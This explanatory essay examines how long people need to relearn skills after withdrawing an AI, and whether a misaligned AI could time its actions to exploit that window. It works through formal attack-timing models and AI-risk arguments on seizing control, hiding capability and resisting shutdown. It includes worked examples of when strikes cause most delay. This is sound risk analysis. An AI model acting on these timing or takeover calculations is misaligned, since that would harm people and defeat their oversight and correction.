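# A misaligned AI's choice of timing and the time people need to relearn skills

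## What the relearning window is and why an opponent could matter

People who hand a task to an AI system usually stop practising it and get worse at it over time. The relearning window is the time between their taking the task back and performing it well enough for the situation. Any organisation that might have to do without its AI has a practical interest in how long this window lasts. The window may also matter for safety if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Unlike an earthquake or an equipment failure, a misaligned AI might wait to act until people are out of practice.

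### A hospital takes its work back

Suppose a hospital has let an AI system check drug doses and order routine tests for ten years. Its managers find reason to think the system has been steering some results, so they switch it off. Nurses and pharmacists must now do the checks by hand. Some last did so a decade ago, and others joined later and have never done it.

The hospital is invented, but health systems do now design an AI tool's off switch before they launch the tool, according to *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026). *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one of them, Nebraska Medicine, has already shelved an AI tool for its cancer registry whose accuracy peaked near 80%. A pilot is the easy case to shut down because the people who did the work before it are presumably still around and still doing it.

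A cyberattack is a better guide to the hard case. On 8 May 2024 ransomware hit Ascension, a Catholic health system with 140 hospitals in at least ten states. KFF Health News reported in *Experts* that staff lost electronic health records, some phones, and systems for ordering tests and medicines. Key systems stayed down for roughly a month. According to National Nurses United, a nurses' union, veterans remembered charting on paper but newer colleagues had never done it, and nurses put together a crash course during the first day. A nurse in Baltimore told The Banner that their training had covered outages of hours, not weeks. Staff also told KFF Health News about a patient who needed intubation after getting the wrong medication, and about a woman who died after a four-hour wait for lab results that never came. Ascension had lost ordinary software, not an AI, and some of the harm surely came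 from missing information rather than rusty skills, but its staff were in much the same position as those of the invented hospital.

Delegation, as distinct from merely using AI, means handing over a task so that people no longer practise it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes what a person can do, how much they depend on AI, and how much work they hand over to it. These need not change together. For example, someone who delegates routine work may become better at supervising it. Skill decay is the loss of ability after practice stops. Residual competence is the share of former ability that remains when relearning begins.

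Residual competence probably does a lot to set the length of the window. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a simple model of why:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate. The first term on the right-hand side is learning, which requires practice (1 − D) and builds on existing skill (H). The small constant ε = 0.01 allows people to start learning with no skill. The second term is forgetting, which increases with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

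If the AI is switched off for good, D is zero, and the time a person needs to get back to 80% of full capability depends on how much they kept. Someone who kept half needs about 1.4/α, someone who kept a twentieth needs about 4.1/α, and someone who kept nothing needs about 5.9/α. Park and colleagues put the timescale of recovery from complete dependency at around 1/(αε), which is 100/α, and call the dependent state nearly inescapable. That looks too pessimistic when the AI is gone for good, because learning in the equation speeds up as skill returns. Their figure would be right if people kept learning at the pace of their first day. Their pessimism is better supported when the AI stays within reach, because a second equation in the model makes delegation grow whenever the AI outperforms the person, and an AI can easily outperform someone who is still relearning.

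### What needs rebuilding

The model treats capability as one quantity. A real organisation may need to rebuild at least three things: the skill of individuals, the number of people who have the skill, and the procedures and teachers that pass it on.

All of them appear in one small, well-described case. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT services firm that had used specialised software to account for its fixed assets for more than ten years. In 2015 the firm dropped the software for strategic reasons, and its accountants had to work out depreciation largely by hand. One accountant had forgotten how, and another, who had started after the software arrived, had never known. Neither could tell the people choosing the replacement what it needed to do, because neither realised how much the old program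 had been doing. For two years, nobody allocated depreciation differences, a step the old program had handled.

The firm did recover. Its accountants studied the regulations, wrote new manuals, took courses at the chamber of commerce and copied the old program's report forms into spreadsheets. They could still open the old program to compare its past figures with their own, and for the hardest cases they hired consultants from the company that had made it. Only three interviewees had direct experience of the change, so the study can't show how long such a recovery usually takes. But a good part of the help came from the discarded system and its maker, and an organisation that has withdrawn an AI out of distrust would have to treat both the AI and its maker with suspicion. It may also have less to copy, because records of the AI's work may be incomplete. Electric utilities use AI to forecast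 demand and prioritise maintenance, and an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most of them could not reconstruct what a system had read or done, or why.

Skill, headcount and procedures are unlikely to return at the same speed. Relearning something usually takes less time than learning it the first time, an effect psychologists call savings. Someone who never acquired the skill, a condition that *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026) calls "never-skilling", lacks this advantage and needs the full time to learn it. An organisation's window therefore seems to lengthen as its veterans retire, even if no individual forgets anything further, and if the last veteran leaves, there is nobody to teach the rest.

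People also have to discard some old procedures. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, distinguishes lost judgement and staff ("capability debris") from workflows that still rely on the AI's outputs after someone has removed the AI ("procedural debris"). Ascension's hospitals had downtime binders with procedures for working without computers. National Nurses United's *Hard Reboot* describes nurses and managers rewriting them after the attack.

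*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity by normal means, but does not specify where it lies for any real system.

### When the delay is itself the failure

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) explains why savings, the quick return of lost skills, are not enough to show that delegation does little harm or that people can relearn when they need to.

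Margondai and colleagues distinguish two things a person needs in order to take over from an AI. The first is state bandwidth, the attention needed to make decisions rather than merely receive the AI's output. It varies over minutes or hours, and a quiet period without AI output restores it. The second is structural capacity, the competence itself, which builds with practice and declines with disuse over weeks to years. A pause can restore attention without restoring competence, so a person may feel in charge but be unable to do the job. As delegation accumulates towards what the paper calls the surrender threshold, people face a re-entry barrier. They become reluctant to work without the AI and doubt their own judgement, and in advanced cases they cannot perform the function at all.

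Margondai and colleagues accept savings in full, and expect skills lost to AI to return faster than people first learned them. But in aviation, in clinical medicine, or where communications have failed, people need the skill at once, and "recovery requires time that the moment of re-entry does not grant." A pilot who needs two weeks of simulator sessions to regain manual flying cannot help if an aircraft must be flown by hand this afternoon. How much delay is too much varies with the task, and some organisations must already put a figure on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that British financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption that the service can bear. A relearning window longer than that is too long, even if it is much shorter than the original training.

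The theory has not been tested, but Margondai and colleagues propose a way to test it. Researchers would follow people who use AI and people who do not, and occasionally have them work unaided. If ordinary skill decay fully explains the loss, unaided performance should decline roughly steadily as delegation accumulates. If there is a threshold, performance should hold up for a while and then drop sharply. The analysis has to look at each person separately, because sharp drops at different points average out to a gentle slope. Whatever the result, the claim about delay requires only a skill that takes some time to return and a task that cannot wait.

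The paper is about ordinary operations and does not consider a hostile AI. Its passage on defence covers operators who have lost communications. In war, an enemy may well have caused that loss, but the paper treats it as a condition of the work. It does not consider anyone choosing the moment of re-entry to their own advantage.

### A threat that responds to its target

An earthquake is a non-responsive hazard, meaning its timing does not depend on how far people have recovered. If such a hazard strikes on average once in twenty years and a relearning window lasts six months, the chance that it strikes during the window is about one in forty. Aftershocks complicate this a little because they cluster in the weeks after a large earthquake, but their timing does not depend on who has finished retraining either.

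A strategic adversary observes its target and chooses when and how to act. The figure of one in forty does not apply to such an opponent. If it can see the window and gains by using it, the chance of an attack inside the window could be close to 100%. It can also choose its tempo, which is the timing and frequency of its actions relative to the other side's recovery. Formal models of timing treat that choice as a trade-off.

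A misaligned AI could be an opponent of this sort without hating anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system may select actions because they make it more likely to complete a task, and that gaining resources or continuing to operate can help with the task without being goals in themselves. Saying that it "chooses" a moment implies no more inner life than saying that a chess program chooses a move. It would, however, need what they call strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond and revise its plans accordingly. They do not assume that every capable system has this ability, and they ask anyone who proposes such a scenario to explain why the system would have it.

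Such an opponent could also choose which cases people face. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* includes an example in which two ways of learning leave people with the same unaided accuracy, 68%, but able to cover different failures of the AI. Average accuracy is a fair guide to how people will cope if cases arrive at random, but it is of little use if an opponent can pick the kinds of case that people get wrong. An opponent might also delay the start of the window. Shelby describes AI systems that degrade silently, returning answers on time and in the right format while the answers get worse. Shelby has ordinary faults in mind, but a misaligned system could produce the same appearance on purpose, and residual competence would keep falling until someone saw a reason to take the work back.

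### The argument in steps

The case for worrying about an opponent runs as follows.

1. Estimates of recovery time come mostly from cases without an opponent, such as natural disasters, equipment failures and changes of software. This is an empirical claim about the historical record. Ascension fits it only in part, because criminals caused the outage, but an attack that starts a recovery is different from one timed to exploit it.
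2. An opponent can pick the period in which people are weak. For human opponents this is an empirical matter. For a misaligned AI it is a conjecture, though tests can examine parts of it, such as whether AI systems notice and use a favourable moment.
3. An opponent can also interrupt the recovery, by acting again before people have finished or by going after the teachers, manuals and practice time on which they rely. Here too the evidence concerns human conflict, and its extension to AI is an extrapolation.
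4. So the estimates may be too hopeful. This is an inference from the other steps and not a finding. Margondai and colleagues, who come close to it, stop at the delay.

All of this assumes that delegating to AI causes skill decay. That is also an empirical claim, and the evidence for AI in particular is still limited. In clinical work, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence in only one study.

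A recovery time taken from the historical record can be too hopeful in two ways. Suppose staff need twelve weeks to retrain after a flood. An opponent could interrupt the retraining and make it take longer. If the opponent only chooses to act while staff are retraining, they may still need the same twelve weeks, but a disaster during those weeks becomes more likely. The historical figure could then be quite accurate as a forecast of recovery time and still mislead a planner who reads it as a measure of danger.

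The argument also holds only if the AI can still act after people have taken their work back, and often it won't be able to. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that operators can disconnect a model that runs on known infrastructure. In that case, the staff of the invented hospital have as long to relearn as their patients' needs allow. The worry applies if other copies of the system are still running, if the system has passed instructions or code to machines that nobody has checked, or if the hospital still depends on other AIs that share the faults of the one it removed. Sienicki and Sienicki note that switching off one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or someone can stop them too.

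## Formal models of when an opponent acts

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, risk analysts argued about how to treat opponents who choose when to act. Political scientists and economists have modelled that choice. This work was about terrorists, states and rival rulers, so applying its models to a misaligned AI, or to people relearning a skill, is an inference.

### Why a fixed probability of attack misleads

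Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear reactors. An analyst draws the ways an accident could unfold as a tree of events, gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed bioterrorism the same way, treating the terrorists' decisions as random events. The method suits a reactor pump, because preparing for the pump's failure doesn't change its chance of failing.

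Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, argue that terrorists and hostile states can observe a defender's vulnerabilities and adapt their plans. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell adds that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards may underestimate the risk. The three instead propose a model in which the defender prepares, the attacker sees some of the preparations and chooses the action that best serves its aims, and the defender then responds.

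Parnell also chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), which includes an example of this sequence. A government chooses between two anthrax vaccines and buys 100 million doses of one. The purchase is too large for the attacker to miss, and the attacker then chooses the attack that will do the most damage despite it. After the attack, the government can distribute only the vaccine it already has.

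Treating the probability of each attack as fixed can overstate how much a defense helps. Suppose planners consider anthrax and smallpox equally likely and equally deadly, and they buy enough vaccine to make anthrax harmless. This halves the danger if the probabilities stay fixed, but barely reduces it if the attacker has seen the purchase and can use smallpox instead. Skill is like vaccine in that it helps only those who have it when the attack comes.

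Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, responded to analysts who saw no fundamental difference between assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks and to natural hazards. In one of their examples, an attacker's chance of success varies from day to day, and the attacker acts only on a day when that chance is at least p. A patient attacker sets a high p, so it waits longer and is more likely to succeed when it acts.

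Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack's chance of success on any given day is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. A defender who averages over all days will estimate it at 50%. Against the same defences, an attacker who waits for a day when the chance is at least 50% succeeds 75% of the time and waits about two days. One who waits for at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time and waits about ten days. A planner who uses people's average readiness similarly underestimates the success rate of an attacker who waits for the months when people are out of practice.

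Such an attacker has to be able to tell good days from bad, and it may be better at this than the defender. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack or lightly against both. If the attacker knows only these odds, it will choose B, and the defender does best to put everything into stopping B, which saves 540,000 lives on average. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, it will switch to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail, and the split defence is better, saving 576,000. An organisation relearning its work could be in a similar position, because an AI that did the work for years may have better records than the managers do of which tasks people struggle with unaided.

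An opponent, unlike a natural disaster, can also adjust its effort in response to preparation. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) shows that as a defender invests more, an attacker who values the target highly may at first increase its effort to compensate, then reduce it, and finally give up. In the paper's example formula, with a target worth 100 to the attacker and a built-in security of 1, the attacker's effort rises from 2.2 to 2.5 as investment goes from 0 to 1.5, then falls to zero at an investment of 9. The chance of damage falls throughout. Retraining staff would therefore not be a mistake merely because it provoked an opponent into trying harder.

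Parnell and colleagues still want probabilities for adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of an attack. Brown and Cox recommend plans that work across the full range of what an attacker might know. Neither approach determines how patient an attacker should be, which is the most important quantity for the relearning window.

### How long to hold a weapon back

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) uses six quantities to model an attacker who has found a flaw that gives access to a target's computers. Using the flaw may reveal it, but if the attacker waits, the target may fix it by chance.

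- The stakes, s, are what the attacker would gain by acting in the current period. The attacker knows today's stakes, but for later periods it knows only how likely each level is.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will act.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that an unused means of attack will still work in the next period.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work in the next period after being used.
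- The discount factor, w, is the present value of one unit of gain a period from now. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9 with periods of a year.
- G(T) is the average gain when the attacker does act, which is the average of all stakes at or above T.

In a simple example, the roll of a six-sided die sets the stakes each year. An attacker with a threshold of 5 acts only when the stakes are 5 or 6, so it acts in a third of years and gains 5.5 on average when it does. With a lower threshold, it would act more often but gain less on average each time.

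Let V be the value of holding the means of attack. If the attacker acts, it gets G(T) now and keeps a means worth wSV in expectation. If it waits, it gets nothing now and keeps wPV. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and solving for V gives

V = Pr(s≥T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T)w(P − S)]

For example, with P = 1, S = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the attacker acts half the time and gains 5 on average when it does, so V = 2.5/0.325, or about 7.7. No other threshold gives a higher V with those values.

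Axelrod and Iliev calculate V for every threshold at ten levels of persistence (P), setting stealth at half of persistence. At P = 0.1 the best threshold is 1, which means acting at once whatever the stakes. It rises to 2 at P = 0.5, 3 at P = 0.8 and 4 at P = 1. Greater stealth lowers the best threshold, which falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8 with persistence fixed at 0.8.

An attacker that acts gives up the difference between wPV and wSV, so it should act when today's stakes are at least w(P − S)V. The loss is small if an unused means would probably have failed by next year anyway. Only high stakes justify acting if the means would have lasted but using it will expose it, because the attacker then gives up a lot.

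When the attacker should act also depends on how much the stakes vary. If they never change, it should act as soon and for as long as it can. If rare events matter far more than ordinary ones, it should wait for higher stakes. Suppose the faces of the die pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. By the formula, the attacker should act only on a roll of 4 or more, whereas with the ordinary payoffs it should also act on a 3.

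One of Axelrod and Iliev's cases is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. It was also well hidden and escaped detection for 17 months. In the model, it is best to use such a weapon early, as Stuxnet's makers apparently did.

The other case resembles delegation more closely, though it involves no computers. By 2010 China controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. Other countries had willingly closed their own production because Chinese supply was cheaper. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production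 outside China so that the same threat would not work again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too soon. Its hold over the importers could have lasted for years, but China used it in a fairly minor dispute.

The importers had handed over a task and lost the capacity to do it, and they had little reason to rebuild that capacity as long as nothing went wrong. An organisation that delegates to a misaligned AI could be in the same position. While the work runs smoothly, few people look for hidden faults and even fewer could recognise one. Persistence is therefore high, and under the model, the AI then has more reason to wait. A quiet record should thus give little comfort, and Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, since an attacker may be saving its best means for later.

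Taking the work back could reverse the incentive. Staff who do the job by hand may notice what the AI had been doing, auditors go through old records, and technicians replace software that might contain something planted. All of this lowers P, which favours acting sooner. If the model applies here, the start of relearning could be especially dangerous for this reason, as well as because people are least competent then.

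Nobody has measured persistence (P) for a misaligned AI's hidden options. For ordinary software, Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of the vulnerabilities in two web browsers over three years, which puts P close to 1. That finding predates AI tools that search for such flaws, and Axelrod and Iliev expected more searching to lower persistence and lead to earlier attacks.

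Some of the model's assumptions fit relearning badly. In the model, the attacker can't affect the stakes, but an AI that still does part of an organisation's work might raise them, for instance by encouraging people to delegate more. An attack that sets back retraining also raises the stakes for the next one. Axelrod and Iliev leave out stakes that depend on their own earlier values, though they note that such stakes would be appropriate over very short intervals. Competence depends heavily on its earlier level, because people who are out of practice this month will mostly still be out of practice next month.

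Suppose the model is extended to an AI that can act only once (S = 0), can foresee how the stakes will change, and gains more from acting when people are less competent. It does better by waiting one more period only if wP times the next period's stakes is greater than today's stakes. With w and P both at 0.9 for a year, the stakes would have to rise by more than 23% in that year. They might rise that fast for a while as people forget, but competence cannot fall below zero, so growth from that source must eventually stop. Once people start to relearn, the stakes shrink every month, and the AI does worse by waiting even if P = 1.

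Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, criticise the original model on similar grounds. They say that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's, and that an attacker also has to count its losses if the target discovers the attack. In their own model, the attacker chooses a date instead of a threshold. They prove that the attacker should act immediately or never if an attack brings the same initial gain whenever it starts, and later gains and losses stay level or fade steadily. In the relearning case, the initial gain would shrink as people relearn their skills, which strengthens the case for acting at once.

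They also simulate gains that drift up and down at random. Acting in the last of ten periods is usually best when the fluctuations are small, but acting near the start is better when they are large. That result deserves less weight because they pick the best date for each simulated history after seeing all of it, which no attacker could do. Like the model they criticise, theirs also leaves out any response by the target.

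### Waiting for a rival to weaken

*Easy targets and the timing of conflict* (Bester and Konrad, 2003) models two rulers, either of whom can start a war at any time. The winner keeps both territories permanently. Each ruler receives a random income every period, which they can consume or spend on war but not save. In the simplest version, whoever spends more wins. The stronger ruler can guarantee victory by spending more than the weaker ruler's entire income, so victory costs less when that income is low. Bester and Konrad find that the two can live in peace until one has a period of sufficiently low income, and then the other attacks.

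In a second version, the outcome of the war depends partly on chance, and each side's odds of winning are proportional to its spending. Each ruler's income is 0.8, 1 or 1.2, and the interest rate is 12%. A ruler with an income of 1.2 facing a rival with 0.8 can expect 8.93 from fighting and 8.08 from waiting, so the ruler fights. Equally matched rulers wait. Bester and Konrad also list 1.2 against 1 as a case for waiting, but the same formula gives 8.12 for fighting and 8.08 for waiting. With this corrected, their example leads to war whenever the incomes are unequal, even if the weaker side is not especially weak.

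How long the peace lasts also depends on the size of the prize, which is all future income from both territories. In the simplest version, the stronger ruler attacks if victory costs less than half the prize. It also attacks if victory costs slightly more than half, because war now avoids the cost of war later. With average incomes of 1 and interest at 12%, half the prize is about 7.4, so a ruler would need more than seven times an average income to be safe. Waiting for a weak moment makes sense only if rulers care little about the future or if a period is very long. An opponent seeking something permanent may find its rival weak enough already. Bester and Konrad also prove that there is always an equilibrium with no delay, because if each side expects the other to attack now, neither gains by holding back.

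Bester and Konrad redraw each ruler's strength at random every period, which is the main difficulty in applying their model to the relearning window. In the model, a ruler who is weak today is no more likely than its rival to be weak tomorrow, whereas people who are relearning will predictably get stronger. They contrast their result with power transition theory, in which strength follows long-term trends and a dominant power may start a war before a rising rival overtakes it. Relearning combines the two situations. Their model gives an opponent a reason to act at the start of the window, when people are an easy target, and power transition theory gives it a reason to act towards the end, before they stop being one. Neither theory covers what a misaligned AI would want or whether it would prefer a bargain to acting at either time.

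### A worked illustration

A small example puts numbers on these ideas. It is an illustration with invented values, and it comes from none of the works above. Suppose an organisation's competence t months after it takes its work back is

H(t) = 1 − 0.7e^(−t/12)

Competence starts at 0.3 and climbs towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the work requires 0.8, the window before people reach that level lasts 12 × ln(3.5), or 15.0 months. A random shock that comes on average once in ten years has about a 12% chance of hitting at least once during those months, but an opponent that can watch the recovery can choose to act within them.

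Suppose each strike halves the organisation's current competence, perhaps by destroying records and tools or driving away instructors, and recovery then continues at the same underlying rate. The harm from a single strike depends on when it comes.

| Month of the strike | Competence before | Competence after | Months added to the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 6.2 |
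| 12 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 10.7 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 13.2 |

A late strike adds almost six times as much delay as an early one, because there is more progress to destroy. But an early strike comes when people are least able to cope with other problems. An opponent that wants a particular disaster to go unmanaged should therefore act at the start, while one that wants to keep people dependent for as long as possible should wait until they have nearly recovered.

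The second plan works less well if the opponent might lose its means of attack before using it. If the unused means is certain to survive, the opponent adds the most delay by waiting until month 15. If the means has a 90% chance of surviving each month, the best time to strike is around month 7, and at 80% it is within the first month. In this example, a thorough search for hidden access would therefore lead the opponent to strike earlier, and the strike would prolong the recovery less.

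The added delay also depends on the shape of the learning curve. In Park, Kim and Han's equation, where learning speeds up as skill returns, a strike at 0.8 adds only about twice as much delay as one at 0.3.

An opponent that can strike repeatedly might prevent recovery. A strike that halves competence from 0.8 leaves 0.4, and returning to 0.8 takes 12 × ln(3), or about 13.2 months. If the first strike comes before the organisation reaches 0.8 and later ones are less than 13.2 months apart, competence stays below 0.8 indefinitely. With one strike a year, it settles into a cycle that peaks at about 0.77. Weaker strikes must come more often to have this effect, less than about 4.0 months apart if each removes a tenth of current competence. A random hazard that strikes once in ten years would leave enough time to recover between most strikes.

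The assumption of an unchanging recovery rate could be wrong in either direction. Savings from earlier learning should make a second relearning faster than the first, at least for people who stay. Exhaustion and resignations could make it slower. Bombing campaigns provide some evidence on how targets recover under repeated attack.

Stealth is a tighter constraint. Let one period be the gap between strikes, and let S = 0.5. After its first strike, the opponent has a 50% chance of being able to make a second and a 25% chance of being able to make a third. Holding the organisation's competence below 0.8 for ten years would take about eight halving strikes, and the chance of reaching the eighth is under 1%. With S = 0.9, that chance is 48%. An opponent whose methods are easy to expose is therefore unlikely to keep competence low permanently. Two strikes could still do considerable damage, because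 if each came just as competence got back to 0.8, they would extend the window from 15 months to about 41.

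## Whether a misaligned AI would wait, act early or have no need to attack

The models of timing assume an opponent that wants to attack and differ only over when it should, but a misaligned AI may not want to attack at all. Writers on AI risk have given reasons for it to act while people are weak, to act before people get stronger, to wait, and to leave people alone because it needs them. None of these writers had the relearning window in mind, so applying any of their arguments to it is an inference.

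### Acting while people are weak

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI catastrophe would probably come at a bad moment. He reasons that training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and that a system that wants influence for its own ends will score well if it understands that good performance brings influence. Such systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless. Some would misbehave and get caught. But if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to adopt a serious remedy.

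As people rely on automation for more tasks, they will eventually reach a point where they could not recover if many automated systems failed together. An AI that misbehaves before that point is likely to lose its position once people recover. After that point, it may gain more from holding influence after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

Christiano expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, partly because recovery would first become impossible during such a period. As an invented example, suppose a society's capacity to recover starts at 100, falls by 2 a year as people delegate more, and has to be at least 60. Without a disaster, that capacity is sufficient for 20 years. If a disaster temporarily lowers it by 15, it can fall short any time after 12.5 years. The disaster is also the initial shock that makes a few automated systems go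 wrong, which increases the disruption and pushes other systems into conditions their training did not cover.

This argument assumes less about the AI than the models of patient attackers do. The AI only has to respond to its incentives when the disaster comes, without having caused it or planned for it years ahead. The argument also complicates the contrast between earthquakes and opponents. If Christiano is right, AI systems are more likely to fail just after an earthquake, so a planner who treats the two events as independent will underestimate the chance of facing both.

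Taking work back from AI also creates a period of weakness, while people relearn how to do it. Retraining one hospital's staff is far too small a disruption to leave a society unable to recover, but a government might come closer to causing that if it ordered every hospital, bank and utility to drop the same suspect system in the same month. Christiano thinks people could hardly withstand a correlated failure without a large and expensive effort to reduce their dependence on machines. That effort would create many such periods of weakness, which is a reason to spread it out and to start before it becomes urgent.

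It is unclear how likely any of this is. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he thinks any precise picture of the catastrophe is very unlikely to be right.

### Acting before people recover

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model of war to humans and AIs with roughly human-level power. Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 1, a war would destroy a fifth of them, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. Since war always destroys something, such a division always exists if the sides agree on the odds. Rational opponents may still fight if they disagree about the odds or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

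The second difficulty is the commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. The declining side may then attack while it still has a good chance of winning, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The rising side may foresee this and strike first. In Goldstein's account, the AIs are the rising side because more data and computing power make them more capable, sometimes abruptly, and because they may start to improve themselves.

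Relearning reverses these roles, making people the rising side, at least in the work they are taking back, and the AI the declining one. An example with invented numbers shows when this could lead to a fight. An AI and a group of people divide resources worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round decides who gets the resources in both rounds and destroys a fifth of those resources. The AI has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance after the people have retrained.

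Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to the AI. If it waits, the people need to offer it only 0.16 in the second round, because that is all it could expect from fighting then. Even if they gave it everything in the first round, it would end up with 1.16, so it fights. Both sides would do better if the people could also commit to leaving the AI 0.3 in the second round. The AI would then get 1.3, and the people would get 0.7 instead of the 0.32 they can expect from war.

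Whether the AI attacks depends heavily on how far its chance of winning would fall, and also on how fast. If the chance fell only from 80% to 40%, the people could keep the peace by giving the AI 0.96 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational opponents may still be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually. Retraining is usually gradual, which counts against an attack.

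Some bargains, however, themselves shift power. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch, which weakens an AI that agrees to have one. Letting people retrain is a similar concession, because the better they can manage without the AI, the more easily they can switch it off.

A more basic obstacle to bargaining is that people make no offers to an AI they haven't found to be misaligned. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes making offers anyway. A schemer here is an AI that acts strategically on its own goals while appearing to cooperate. If it revealed its misalignment, ended its sabotage or reported security flaws, people would donate to a foundation that represents its interests. The main difficulty is that people may struggle to make believable promises, though Redwood Research is tentatively optimistic that they can. Such a deal could be useful during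 retraining, when an honest account of what the AI had been doing would save people a lot of work.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models the human side of the commitment problem in two periods. In the first, people and an AI share resources under an agreement. People can then preserve that agreement by halting the transition to a more capable and independent AI, or let the transition go ahead and make a new agreement with the stronger AI.

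Mohseni proves that people halt the transition if the new agreement would give them less than the old one. If they would halt at given levels of AI independence, AI bargaining power and human losses from conflict, they would also halt at any higher levels that still allow an agreement. Some of these halts are wasteful, because a different division in the second period would have left one side better off and neither worse off. The AI could prevent this waste if it could commit in the first period to a later share. But it may later be able to outthink whoever enforces the commitment, so Mohseni recommends making such arrangements while people still have leverage.

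The AI in this model does nothing to prevent the halt. If it foresees one, it has a reason to act during the first period, though not necessarily by attacking. Mohseni also considers an AI that people would halt if they knew how capable it was. All highly capable AIs then hide their capability, including aligned ones that value continuing, if highly capable AIs are not too common and the burden of hiding is small enough relative to the chance of getting caught. Hiding is much less risky than fighting, so an AI that expects a halt would presumably try hiding first.

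Relearning seems more threatening to the AI than Mohseni's halt, which stops the AI's future growth but lets it keep the position it has. When people take work back, the AI loses some of that position. Retraining is also hard to hide from an AI that draws up staff schedules or handles staff email.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, offers a way to estimate how much the threat of shutdown matters. An AI earns a reward of r each period and has a probability p of being shut down in each. It can remove this risk forever by seizing control, which always succeeds, takes up one period and has a one-off cost of C. With w as the discount factor, the two choices are worth

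never seizing control: r / (1 − w(1 − p))

seizing control now: −C + wr / (1 − w)

With r = 1 and w = 0.99, if the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, never seizing control is worth about 50, and the AI gains from seizing control if the cost is below 48.75. If the chance is 10%, never seizing control is worth only about 9, and the AI would accept a cost of almost 90. Saklakov points out that expecting an imminent human attack would increase the AI's incentive to seize control in this way. If people retrain to guard against a takeover, so that they can manage without the AI and switch it off, the retraining raises the chance of shutdown and could prompt the AI to seize control.

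If p = 0, however, never seizing control is worth 100 and seizing it is worth at most 99, so an AI that people depend on too heavily to switch off has no reason to attack. In this model, deep dependence prevents conflict, and the danger begins when people try to end that dependence. Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, though, and an AI that might fail would be more cautious than the one in the model.

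### Waiting while people get weaker

If nobody is trying to take work back from AI, a misaligned AI may benefit from waiting. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI planning it. These institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services. If AI does this work, institutions no longer depend on people in the same way. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't.

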